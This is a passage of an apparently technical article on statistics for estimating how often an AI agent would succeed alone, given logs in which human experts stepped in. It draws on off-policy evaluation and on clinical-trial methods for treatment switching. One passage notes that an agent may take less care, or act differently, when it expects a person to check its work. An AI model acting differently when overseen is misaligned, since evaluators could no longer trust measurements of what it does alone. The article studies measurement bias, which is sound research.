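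These results show that advice can do worse than a neutral message, but the neutral message is also a form of help. An agent without any message might have failed in the same 20 cases. An earlier experiment in the same study included a baseline without messages, although its software still made agents wait out rate limits. On tasks with rate limits, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 21 of 48 runs at baseline, 43 with guidance and 46 with the neutral message. Compared with no message, guidance therefore rescued many more runs than it spoiled, which is all the 60% limit requires.

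The same baseline is evidence against the assumption that experts help only runs that would otherwise fail. Of the baseline runs, 44% succeeded, so an expert who stepped in after every rate-limit error would have interrupted many runs that were going to succeed anyway. For GPT-4.1, 34 of 48 runs (71%) succeeded. If the 70 interrupted runs in the example would have succeeded unaided as often as GPT-4o mini's baseline runs, V would be about 43% instead of 12%.

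The written guides in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* also helped on balance. Besides the 20 gains and 14 losses with a limit of 25 steps, the audit found 8 gains and 5 losses with a limit of 15, though neither difference is statistically significant. Some of the losses are probably due to chance, because the 22 tasks without a guide also produced one gain and one loss at 15 steps. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed on one attempt and fail on the next in a quarter of all pairs, with or without help. Comparing separate runs can therefore measure only the balance of gains and losses, and can't prove that help spoiled a particular run.

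That balance probably depends on the kind of help and when it comes. Sawarni and colleagues randomised reviews of agents' tool calls and found that the estimated effects varied by agent and type of task. A competent expert who takes over from the agent is unlikely to do net harm, so 60% is then a reasonable upper limit. If the expert only sends written advice, it seems wiser to allow for some net harm, such as the 5 runs in the table.

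### When only some situations are missing

Most records lie between full support and none. Suppose that in 40% of runs of the login task, the agent logs in at once and succeeds three times out of four, as before. In another 40%, the password is wrong, and the expert tosses a coin to decide whether to step in. The agent succeeds in a quarter of the wrong-password runs that the expert leaves alone. In the remaining 20%, the account locks, and the expert always steps in.

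Of 100 runs, the expert leaves 60 untouched, and 35 of those succeed. The simple bounds on the unassisted success rate V are therefore 35% and 75%, depending on how many of the other 40 runs would have succeeded without help. In the wrong-password runs, a coin flip decides whether the expert helps, so the untouched runs can represent the helped ones. Each untouched wrong-password run gets a flag weight of 1/0.5 = 2, which brings the weighted successes to 30 + 2 × 5 = 40. Only the 20 locked-account runs, where the expert always steps in, remain unknown, so V lies between 40% and 60%. Randomising help in every situation would remove this gap.

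Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, divide the target policy's value in the same way, into a part that the data determine and a part that they do not. They then narrow the unknown part by assuming smoothness, which means that similar situations have similar chances of success. Let μ(x) be the chance that the agent succeeds alone from a situation x, and d(x, x′) the distance between two situations. They assume that

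|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

for some number L. Each situation with support then limits the value of μ in the situations without it, and the limits become looser with distance.

For example, an expert might check a coding agent's work once, at a fixed point, and take over whenever more than three tests are failing. The agent continues alone in the 60% of runs with three or fewer failing tests and succeeds in half of them. When exactly three tests are failing, it succeeds 40% of the time. The remaining 40% of runs all have five failing tests, so the expert takes over. Without any assumption about how the agent would have done in those runs, V is between 30% and 70%. If each additional failing test changes the chance of success by at most 5 percentage points, the agent would succeed alone in 30% to 50% of the runs with five failures, and V is between 42% and 50%. It may also be reasonable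 to assume that more failing tests never improve the agent's chances. The agent would then succeed in at most 40% of those runs, which lowers the upper limit on V to 46%.

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on Yahoo front page records. They estimated how often users would click on articles that a simulated logging policy had never shown to similar users. With L = 1, the bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than those without a smoothness assumption. A fitted model that extrapolated to the missing cases overestimated the click rate.

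L is hard to choose because differences between situations with support can show that a proposed value is too small, but no data can show that it is large enough for the situations without support. Manski makes a similar point about continuity, which guarantees that nearby situations have similar outcomes but does not specify how near they must be. This matters for agents because experts may step in exactly where the chance of success changes abruptly. If an account locks after the fifth wrong password, the agent's chance of success may be 40% after the fourth and zero after the fifth, even though the two situations differ by only one attempt.

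Distance is also hard to define for an agent's history, which can contain thousands of words. Khan and colleagues warn that when situations have a large number of dimensions, most of them are far apart and the bounds become loose. An evaluator would have to reduce each history to a few numbers, such as the count of failing tests, and hope they capture what matters.

Their method also covers only a single decision. In a longer run, the agent's chance of success after a third error depends partly on what it would do after a fourth. If the expert always steps in at the fourth error, the data do not determine the chance of success after the third either, so one cannot extrapolate from it.

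Fitting a model to predict the missing outcomes gives a single number instead of a range, but requires stronger assumptions. When Sachdeva and colleagues weakened such a model by removing some of its inputs, the methods that depended on it became much less accurate. Two models can also fit every observed run equally well but predict different outcomes after a locked account, so those runs can't be used to choose between them.

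### Asking a question that the data can answer

An evaluator who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can estimate something other than V. In the locked-account example, the evaluator can use the data to estimate the success rate when the expert steps in after every locked account and at no other time. For this estimate, helped locked-account runs count once, untouched wrong-password runs count twice, and helped wrong-password runs don't count. If the agent completes three quarters of its tasks after the expert unlocks the account, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 55%. A company that plans to keep an operator on call for locked accounts may find this figure more useful than V, but it would be misleading as a measure of what the agent can do alone.

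The evaluator could also count a locked account as a failure. The success rate is then exactly 40%, the probability that the agent completes the task without ever locking the account. The same figure was only a lower bound on V.

Sachdeva and colleagues consider changing the target policy by removing every unsupported action and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. If the expert always cancels a certain command, for example, the evaluator would estimate the success rate of an agent that never issues it. That estimate is relevant only if the developer blocks the command and the agent then chooses among its other actions in the same proportions as before. The approach also performed poorly in their learning experiments, possibly because it often ruled out the best action.

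Their preferred remedy is to consider only policies whose unsupported behaviour has a total probability below some limit. An evaluator can't choose a different agent to assess, but can use the same limit to decide how to report the result. If the unsupported share is 2%, V can be at most two points above the weighted average of successes, apart from sampling error, and a single figure is accurate enough for most purposes. If the share is 20% or 70%, the evaluator should report the range.

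## Loss of precision as runs get longer

If the expert always leaves the agent some chance of acting alone, weighting the runs removes the bias in estimating the unassisted success rate V. V can still be very hard to estimate, because the expert has many chances to step in during a long run, and few long runs finish without an intervention.

### How quickly untouched runs disappear

Suppose the expert can step in at K decision points during a run, and does so at random with the same probability e at each. A run stays untouched with probability (1 − e)^K. The flag weight is 1/(1 − e)^K for untouched runs and zero for all others. Its average is 1, but its second moment (the average of its square) is

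(1 − e)^K × [1/(1 − e)^K]² = (1 − e)^−K.

The variance of a single run's contribution to the estimate is therefore V(1 − e)^−K − V², compared with V − V² for an unassisted run. For an agent that succeeds half the time, this gives:

| Intervention probability e | Decision points K | Untouched runs | Runs needed for a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 100% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 450 |
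| 0.1 | 10 | 35% | 470 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 12% | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.5% | 39,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3 in 100,000 | 7.5 million |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 205,000 |

When e is small, (1 − e)^K is close to exp(−eK), where eK is the average number of interventions per run. The loss therefore depends on how often the expert intervenes per run, and length matters only because longer runs give the expert more opportunities to intervene. In ProSoftArena, a human intervened 3.9 times per task with one model. If those interventions came at random, only about 2% of runs would have none.

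A run of 400 actions with three fixed review points has K = 3, because each of the agent's other actions contributes a factor of one to the run's weight. Interventions in runs the agent had no chance of completing alone don't affect the variance either, because the variance is V times the average weight of the agent's successful unassisted runs, minus V².

With 100 assisted runs, e = 0.1 and K = 100, there is a 99.7% chance that no run stays untouched, which makes the estimate zero. In about one such evaluation in 750, an untouched run succeeds and the estimate is 37,600%. These results average out to the agent's true success rate of 50%, so the estimate is unbiased, but almost every evaluator would report that the agent never succeeds. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves a similar pattern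 for a broad class of environments. As runs get longer, the weight of a typical run shrinks towards zero while the variance of the estimate grows exponentially.

The mixture weight, which depends on how likely an action was and not on who took it, can avoid much of this loss. Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices and the agent gets each one right 96.6% of the time, so V is again 50%. If the expert is always right and e = 0.1, the variance per run is 0.22 with mixture weights and 3.86 with flag weights, compared with 0.25 for unassisted runs.

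However, harmless differences between the expert and the agent, like the differences in wording described earlier, reduce precision more as runs get longer. Suppose each decision point offers two equally good ways to proceed, and the agent uses each half the time while the expert always uses the first. With e = 0.1, every decision multiplies the second moment by 1.01, so it reaches 2.7 after 100 decisions and 152 after 500. For a standard error of five percentage points, the evaluator would need about 450 runs if each had 100 decisions, and about 30,000 if each had 500.

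### Effective sample size

Evaluators often summarise the loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of runs by the agent alone that would give the same precision as the weighted runs. For N runs with weights wᵢ, the usual formula is

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which for a large sample is approximately N/(1 + variance of the weights). With flag weights and a constant e, it is simply the number of untouched runs. A hundred assisted runs with e = 0.1 and K = 20 are worth about 12.

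*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) derives the formula in full and shows how rough it is. The formula ignores the outcomes, so it gives the same answer whatever the evaluator wants to estimate. It also ignores bias, and its result always lies between 1 and N, however good or poor the estimate. In the earlier task with two choices and e = 0.4, the formula equates 100 runs with mixture weights to 71 unassisted runs, but they estimate V as precisely as 288 unassisted runs would.

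### How many runs are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general rule for the number of runs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here D is the average logarithm of the weight over runs that the agent produces alone:

D = average of log W over unassisted runs.

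"The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" proves that a sample of roughly exp(D) is necessary and sufficient, provided that log W, the log of a run's weight, does not vary much around its average over unassisted runs, D. If D is proportional to the number of decisions, the required sample grows exponentially with run length. For flag weights with a constant probability e of intervention at each of K decision points, exp(D) is (1 − e)^−K, which is the average number of assisted runs needed to get one without an intervention. With e = 0.1, that is about 8 runs for 20 decision points and about 38,000 for 100. The estimate only starts to be informative at these sample sizes, and a standard error of five percentage points takes many more runs.

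The divergence can give a much smaller number of samples than the variance does. In one example, the data come from 100 fair coin flips and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence gives about 3,700 samples and the variance about 2.8 million. The lower figure could be wrong by a factor of 50 in either direction, because log W varies a good deal in this case. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives conditions based on the second moment, as in the variance calculation. For flag weights with a constant e, the two agree because every unassisted run has the same weight.

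When success is rare, the divergence should compare only the agent's successful unassisted runs with the assisted runs. For V = 1%, e = 0.1 and K = 20, flag weights then require about 820 runs, compared with 100 runs by the agent alone. But if the evaluator can use mixture weights, a good expert reduces the number, from 100 to about 5 in the earlier two-step example with V = 1%. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate's relative error approaches zero exactly when the number of runs grows faster than W/V for a typical successful unassisted run.

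An evaluator can't safely use the estimated standard error to judge whether the sample is large enough. If all 100 runs have a weight of zero, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that an estimate can pass this check long before it is accurate. In the coin example, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million, even when the actual error was large.

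They suggest checking the largest weight's average share of the total weight, and accepting the sample if this is below, say, 1%. For flag weights with a constant e, this requires more than 100 untouched runs. They also give a case where the check fails. Half of the target's probability is on one outcome that rarely appears in the data, and all the weights are equal until it does. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.5 instead of 1.

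### A test on language-model agents

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on agents in four text environments. The agent looks up facts to answer questions in HotpotQA, does simulated science experiments in ScienceWorld, does household tasks in ALFWorld, and buys products from a simulated shop in WebShop. ALFWorld scores only success or failure, while the others give partial credit.

For HotpotQA and ScienceWorld, the data came from each agent before the further training that produced the target policy. For ALFWorld and WebShop, the data came mainly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Meta, while the targets were models trained for the task. In some cases the data also came from sibling versions of the target, but never from the target itself.

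Liu and colleagues made five variants of each target by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran the variants to find their true scores, then tested how well each method ranked the variants without data from those runs. With half the actions random, the natural logarithm of a run's weight reached 24 nats in HotpotQA, 18 in ScienceWorld, 35 in ALFWorld and 28 in WebShop. A difference of 18 nats is a factor of 66 million, and 35 nats is a factor of more than a quadrillion. The logarithm of a flag weight with e = 0.1 would reach 18 nats after about 170 decision points.

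The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 an exactly reversed one:

| Method | Mean over six comparisons | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 to +0.21 |
| Importance sampling, divided by the sum of the weights | +0.48 | 0.00 to +0.97 |
| Doubly robust (weights combined with a fitted model) | −0.15 | −0.90 to +0.40 |
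| Direct method (a model of rewards alone) | −0.07 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Fitted Q (a model of future reward for each action) | +0.10 | −0.21 to +0.82 |
| ADWM (a learned simulator of the environment) | +0.82 | +0.67 to +0.90 |

The +0.48 correlation for weighted importance sampling is largely spurious. One run often had nearly all the weight, and Liu and colleagues attribute the high correlations to ties between numbers too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Some doubly robust estimates reached 6 × 10²⁰, although no true score can exceed one.

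Fitted Q at first scored about +0.9 in every comparison because its formula automatically lowered the estimate as the share of random actions rose. Liu and colleagues corrected this, but the test still has a weakness, because more random actions nearly always meant a lower true score. Based on the published scores, ranking the variants by their share of random actions, without using any runs, would have averaged about +0.93 on the five comparisons that involve a single target, while ADWM averaged +0.82.

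Each of those comparisons has only five points, and the sixth has ten. For one of the ALFWorld comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for ADWM's correlation runs from −0.91 to +1.00.

The study also measures ranking, not the accuracy of estimated success rates. In the same ALFWorld comparison, ADWM predicted a score of 0.55 for the target, which succeeded 15% of the time, and 0.54 for random actions, which never succeeded. An evaluator could not use these scores to estimate V, even though they put most of the variants in the right order.

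None of the data came from runs in which an expert intervened. The ratios were also only approximate, for two reasons. The models generating the data always chose the most likely next token, so their token probabilities were not the actual probabilities of their actions, and the software sometimes replaced an invalid command with a different one. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the poor results. They are good evidence against weighting whole runs when two models differ over many steps, but they don't show how well weighting works when an expert intervenes only occasionally.

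### Making the weights less extreme

The simplest remedies change the weights after the evaluator has calculated them, which introduces bias. Self-normalising divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with that limit.

Suppose half of the agent's unassisted runs follow a routine path, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the expert never intervenes. The other half take a long detour, where the agent succeeds 20% of the time and only one run in 100 has no intervention, as happens when e = 0.1 and there are 44 decision points. The unassisted success rate V is then 50%. Runs without intervention have a weight of 1 on the routine path and 100 on the detour.

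| Method | Average estimate from 50 runs | Average estimate from very many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 50% | 50% |
| Self-normalised | 69% | 50% |
| Clipped at 10 | 41% | 41% |
| Clipped at 10 and self-normalised | 76% | 75% |

In 50 runs, there is a 78% chance that no untouched detour appears. If none appears, the self-normalised estimate is the success rate on the routine path, about 80%. Elvira and colleagues note that this kind of bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N but can be substantial in small samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that self-normalising still requires a sample size of roughly exp(D).

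In this example, clipping reduces the standard error from 45 points to 8, but the estimate remains nine points too low no matter how many runs the evaluator collects. This happens because clipping lowers only the large weights, which belong to the kinds of runs the expert usually interrupts. If the agent did better on those runs than on routine ones, the combined method would err in the other direction. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) replaces the largest weights with values from a curve fitted to them, which is less arbitrary than a fixed limit. But if the data contain no untouched detours, there are no large weights to smooth.

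### Weighting steps instead of runs

Precup and colleagues also proposed per-step weights, which multiply each reward by only the ratios up to the step that earned it. This can help when a task awards points along the way, because the weight on an early point is a short product. When the evaluator scores success only at the end, the single reward is weighted by the full product, so the estimate is the same as before unless the outcome was settled early and the later interventions made no difference.

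Shorter products don't always reduce variance, even when rewards arrive during the run. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed a two-step task where the estimate's variance is 0.23 with whole-run weights and 0.27 with per-step weights. Dropping factors from the product reduces the variance of each reward's contribution, but it can increase the correlation between contributions.

Methods for training language models often go further and give each token only its own ratio. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this corrects the agent's actions at the histories in the data, but those histories still come from the behaviour policy. In the two-step task where the agent chooses correctly half the time and assisted runs do so 70% of the time, correcting only the second choice gives an estimated success rate of 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, while the true rate is 25%. The estimate is too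 high because the expert's help still increases how often runs reach the second choice.

Correcting every step separately does not solve this. Removing the expert from either of two steps lowers the success rate from 49% to 35%, a loss of 14 points. Subtracting both losses gives 21%, which is too low because each loss was calculated with the expert still present at the other step. With five such steps, the same calculation gives −7%, while the true success rate is 3%. Hu and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of the squared total difference between the policies over the run. For assisted runs, the bound is at most 2(eK)², which is two percentage points if the expert intervenes once in ten runs. At two interventions per run, it exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

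*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) makes the same distinction for training, where whole-run ratios and token ratios give unbiased estimates of different quantities. A training algorithm can use token ratios because it makes small changes and then collects new data, whereas an evaluator has to remove the expert's influence from the entire run at once.

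Effective sample sizes calculated over single tokens can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) use one to control training in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, and point out that length alone does not lower it. In the example with the expert's harmless habit, the effective sample size for single decisions is 99% of the number of decisions, however long the runs are, but for whole runs of 500 decisions it is less than 1% of the number of runs.

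### Weighting the states that runs reach

Another way to avoid long products is to compare how often the agent reaches a state alone and with the expert. Suppose the agent produces a working build of a program in 50% of unassisted runs and 80% of assisted ones, and the expert never steps in after that. Runs with a working build get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and runs without one get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. By comparison, the flag weights would be 194 if there were 50 earlier decision points with e = 0.1. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that when such state ratios stay bounded, the variance can grow with the square of the run's length instead of exponentially.

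This works only if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. Suppose assisted runs succeed 60% of the time with a working build and 10% without one. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%. But if the expert's builds are cleaner and the agent succeeds only 40% of the time from its own working builds, V is 25%. The evaluator would also have to estimate the 50% from the assisted runs, and Liu, Bacon and Brunskill warn that estimated ratios often introduce bias.

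A language model's next action can depend on everything in its context, so only the whole history is sure to be a complete state. Each history can arise in only one way, so its ratio is still the full product of the action ratios. Kallus and Uehara's *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that treating the history as the state leaves the best achievable precision unchanged. It also shows that, without a shorter state, the variance must grow exponentially unless the two policies become more alike as the run goes on. Their companion paper, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), shows that even a single long run can be enough if a compact state exists and the environment follows the same rules throughout. To use such a state for an agent, the evaluator has to show that the expert's earlier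 help no longer affects what the agent does.

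## Interventions as interruptions with unrecorded causes

The weights described so far assume the evaluator knows the intervention probability e(h). When the expert is a person acting on judgement, the evaluator must estimate e(h) from the log, which may not record why the expert intervened. Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades, because patients in clinical trials often change treatment partway through.

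### Censoring

Survival analysis studies the time until an event such as death or failure. A censored observation stops before the event, so the researcher knows only that the event had not happened by then. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models by recording the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its part in an episode. It treats an agent that reaches step 20 without making such a claim as censored. This cut-off is harmless because the limit is the same for every agent and carries no information about what any of them would have done next.

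Censoring is informative when the cut-off is related to the outcome it hides. *Leveraging External Controls for Treatment Switching in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes the standard medical example. Patients usually switch treatment after their disease has progressed, and progression strongly predicts death, so the patients who switch would not have survived as long as those who stay.

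An expert's first intervention censors the unassisted run in the same way, because the log after that point shows the agent and the expert working together. *Inverse Probability Weighting for Recurrent Event Models* (2025) describes the usual correction in medicine. Analysts discard each patient's record from the point where the patient switches treatment, and weight the patients who remain by the inverse of their probability of not having switched. This is the same as the flag weight, except that the analysts estimate the probability from the data.

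The evaluator could fit a model that predicts, at each decision, whether the expert will step in. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* models a different event, but its logistic regression would suit this purpose. It has a separate baseline for each step and terms for the experimental conditions. For an assisted run, the terms might be the number of recent errors or the time since the agent last made progress. The fitted probabilities then replace e(h) in the flag weight.

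### What the log has to contain

These weights remove the bias only under an assumption called sequential exchangeability. Let Y⁰ be the outcome that a run would have if the expert gave no help from now on. Then for every history h in which nobody has yet intervened,

P(Y⁰ = 1 | h, expert steps in) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | h, expert holds back).

The equation means that once the evaluator knows the recorded history, the expert's decision to step in gives no further information about how the agent would have done alone. Latimer, Abrams and colleagues, in *Assessing methods for dealing with treatment switching in clinical trials*, call the medical version "no unmeasured confounders" and describe it as untestable. The left-hand side is about runs the expert interrupted, and nobody sees how those would have ended otherwise.

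The assumption holds if the expert sees only the transcript and the evaluator later has the same transcript. The expert may be skilled, tired or impatient, and may step in far more often on bad runs than on good ones. None of this matters, because two runs with identical transcripts have the same prospects whichever one the expert happens to interrupt. (The weights also need support, so the expert must sometimes hold back.)

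However, the evaluator must also use everything in the transcript that influenced the expert and bears on the outcome. Suppose the expert steps in because the agent's written plan misreads the task, but the evaluator's model includes only the number of errors. Accounting for the number of errors then doesn't make the runs comparable, although accounting for the full log would have.

The assumption fails when the expert can see something that the log doesn't record. Suppose a server's disk is nearly full in half of all runs. The agent alone succeeds in 20% of those runs and 80% of the others, so V is 50%. The expert can see the disk usage, which isn't in the log, and steps in before the transcripts differ in 80% of the runs with a nearly full disk and 20% of the rest. Of 100 runs, 50 stay untouched. Ten of these have a nearly full disk, and 2 of them succeed. The other 40 have enough space,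 and 32 succeed. An evaluator who has only the transcripts sees that the expert steps in half the time, so they count each untouched run twice and get 68%. If the log included disk usage, the weights would be 5 for runs with a nearly full disk and 1.25 for the rest, and the estimate would be (2 × 5 + 32 × 1.25)/100 = 50%.

An expert who knows of a trap ahead causes the same error if only some runs contain the trap and the log does not record which, or if the evaluator pools several tasks without recording which ones have traps. If every run of a task contains the same trap, the expert's knowledge of it does not vary between runs, so the decision to step in still depends on the transcript alone.

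Logging software can cause a third failure. When an expert reads a proposed command and replaces it, some systems save only the replacement. In the earlier task with two choices, the flag weights gave the correct success rate of 25% for an expert who interrupted only wrong proposals. If the log lacks the proposals, the evaluator knows only that the expert intervened on 40% of steps, so they give every untouched run a weight of 2.78 and estimate a success rate of 69%.

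Evaluators can prevent much of this by saving each proposal before the expert changes it, along with whatever else was on the expert's screen. They can also ask experts to note why they intervened, which helps show what else to record. These notes can't go into the model of e(h), because experts don't write them when they choose not to intervene.

### How wrong the estimate could be

If the records may omit some causes of intervention, the evaluator can ask how strong those causes would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose that, among runs with the same recorded history, the odds that the expert steps in differ by at most a factor of Γ between runs that would have failed alone and runs that would have succeeded. Odds ratios are symmetric, so the odds of unassisted success also differ by at most a factor of Γ between interrupted and uninterrupted runs with that history.

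In the earlier example of 100 assisted runs, V = 0.12 + 0.70q, where q is the unknown success rate that the 70 interrupted runs would have had without help. The untouched runs succeeded 40% of the time. If the log contains nothing else of use, the limits are:

| Largest odds ratio, Γ | Range for q | Range for V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sequential exchangeability) | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% to 57% | 30% to 52% |
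| 5 | 12% to 77% | 20% to 66% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 12% to 82% |

The data don't determine Γ, but examples help in judging its size. In the disk-space example Γ is about 4.5, so one useful number on a second screen can make the estimate very uncertain.

The uncertainty also compounds over a run. If unrecorded causes can make the factor for each decision up to 1.2 times too small, they can make the whole weight about six times too small after ten decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) finds that even a little confounding at every decision can badly bias the estimate, so it derives worst-case bounds for cases where the unrecorded cause affects a single decision. These bounds would suit an expert who reviews each run once, at a fixed point, with access to outside information.

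### When the agent knows that help is available

The agent may also behave differently when it has someone to ask, and a complete log does not solve this problem. If so, untouched runs and the early parts of interrupted runs reflect a different policy from the one the agent follows when it works alone.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that in 500,000 interactive sessions, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting.

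When an agent stops to ask an expert for help, what would have happened in an unassisted run depends on why it stopped. An agent that asks which of two approaches to take could probably have picked one, so the question is not a sign that it would have failed. An agent without a password may be stuck. An agent may also take less care when it expects a person to check its work, in which case its record with an expert present would understate what it can do alone.

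Hiding the expert is the best way to keep the expert's presence from changing the agent's behaviour. If the agent gets the same instructions as in an unassisted run, with no mention of help, it can learn of the expert only from the first intervention. The analysis discards everything after that point, so the part it keeps is unaffected. If the runs have already been recorded, the evaluator can run the agent alone a few times and compare its opening steps with those of the assisted runs, for example by counting how often it asks the user questions or tests its own code. A difference would show that the expert's presence affects the agent's behaviour. Similar openings are weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the agent might change its behaviour only when it gets into difficulty.

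### Why people interrupt

It is tempting to assume that people step in because the agent is failing. Anthropic's study also sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, with Claude as the classifier. The most common reasons were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue independently | 7% |
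| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The requirements changed | 5% |

The list is not exhaustive, but at least the last three reasons, which account for 19% of interruptions, are little evidence of whether the agent was failing. Even a correction does not prove that the agent would have failed, because the agent might have found the mistake itself when it ran its tests.

The reasons also bias the estimate in different directions. A user who already has the help they need probably interrupts a run that is going well, while a user who gives up on a hanging session interrupts one that is going badly. A change of requirements may be unrelated to the agent's progress, in which case censoring the run at that point would not bias the estimate. A log with a single "interrupted" flag does not distinguish these cases.

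The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for new users to about 9% for experienced users, even though experienced users more often let Claude run without approving each action. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. An intervention model fitted to one group could therefore be wrong for the other. The figures may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a new default on several plans that replaces manual review of the agent's actions, partly because users were approving 97% of permission prompts.

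### Switching treatment in clinical trials

Cancer drug trials often let control patients switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. Trials of other drugs give rescue medication to patients who are doing badly. Regulators call these intercurrent events. ICH, the international council that harmonises rules for drug trials, defines them in its training material as events after the start of treatment that affect the interpretation or existence of the measurements.

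ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), addresses what a trial should estimate when such events occur. *Adjusting for time-varying treatment switches in randomized clinical trials* (2023) distinguishes two answers. A treatment-policy estimand compares the treatments as patients used them, including any switches. A hypothetical estimand is the effect the trial would have found if nobody had switched. For an agent, the assisted success rate corresponds to the treatment-policy estimand and V to the hypothetical estimand.

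The choice can cause disagreement. EFSPI (2025), a federation of statisticians in the drug industry, gives the example of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin. The manufacturer wanted to estimate the drug's effect if no patient had received rescue medication, whereas the US regulator compared "dapagliflozin plus rescue" with "control plus rescue". The two sides were asking different questions, so no statistical method could have settled the disagreement.

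Including or excluding patients who switch treatment can also change the estimate a lot. Morden, Lambert and colleagues, in *Assessing methods for dealing with treatment switching in randomised controlled trials*, describe a trial of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab in which 75% of control patients eventually switched to the drug. The estimated median survival gain was 17.9 months with these patients excluded and 7 months with them included. Morden and colleagues think the true gain lies between the two.

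Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, described above, is one of the two main ways statisticians estimate what would have happened without treatment switching. *Leveraging External Controls for Treatment Switching in Randomized Controlled Trials* credits it to Robins and Finkelstein (2000). The method depends on sequential exchangeability.

The rank-preserving structural model of Robins and Tsiatis (1991) does not require the analyst to know why patients switched. As Morden and colleagues explain, it divides a patient's survival into time off the drug, T_A, and time on it, T_B, and assumes that the drug stretches survival by a constant factor a. Without the drug, the patient would have survived for

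U = T_A + T_B / a.

If a is 2, a patient who lived for 10 months before switching and 12 months after would have lived for 16 months without the drug. The analyst tries different values of a until U has the same distribution in both arms of the trial. Random assignment guarantees that the two distributions match at the true value of a, regardless of why patients switched.

The method assumes that the drug works equally well for everyone, whenever they start it. That assumption is hard to accept for help given to an agent, since one intervention may fix a typing error and another may provide the only route to the answer. The method also needs two randomly formed groups with different amounts of help, which ordinary logs don't contain. Structural nested mean models extend the same reasoning to outcomes such as success and let the effect vary.

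Latimer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated cancer trials, where they knew the true answer. In one scenario, with 1,000 simulated trials of 500 patients each, 58% of the eligible control patients switched. The table gives the average error in the control group's mean survival without switching, beside the nearest equivalent for assisted runs:

| Method | Equivalent for assisted runs | Average error |
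|---|---|---|
| Analyse patients as assigned | Overall assisted success rate | +8.2% |
| Exclude patients who switched | Success rate of untouched runs | −9.9% |
| Censor at the switch, without weights | Treat interventions as uninformative cut-offs | +17.7% |
| Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights | Flag weights with an estimated e(h) | −2.3% |
| Rank-preserving structural model | Requires randomised groups | −1.4% |
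| Two-stage (estimate the drug's effect on switchers, then remove it) | Estimate the effect of help, then remove it | +0.6% |

The two obvious corrections, unweighted censoring and excluding switchers, were both worse than no correction. Unweighted censoring overestimates survival because it removes patients just after their disease has progressed, when their risk of death is high. Excluding switchers probably underestimates survival because it removes patients who lived long enough to switch.

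The weights performed well in a simulation where Latimer and colleagues knew every factor that affected both switching and survival and gave them all to the method. Real data may not meet this condition. The simulation shows that estimated weights can work when sequential exchangeability holds, but not how often it holds.

The weights also became unreliable when about 95% of eligible patients switched, which left as few as four to eight who had not. In three of four such scenarios, weighting did worse than no correction. A version that left out one variable, the patient's willingness to switch, did much better. That variable predicted switching but not survival, so including it made the weights more extreme without removing any bias. An evaluator should likewise leave out of e(h) anything that affects whether the expert intervenes but not whether the agent would succeed. Time of day might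 be one such variable.

### Counting interventions as failures

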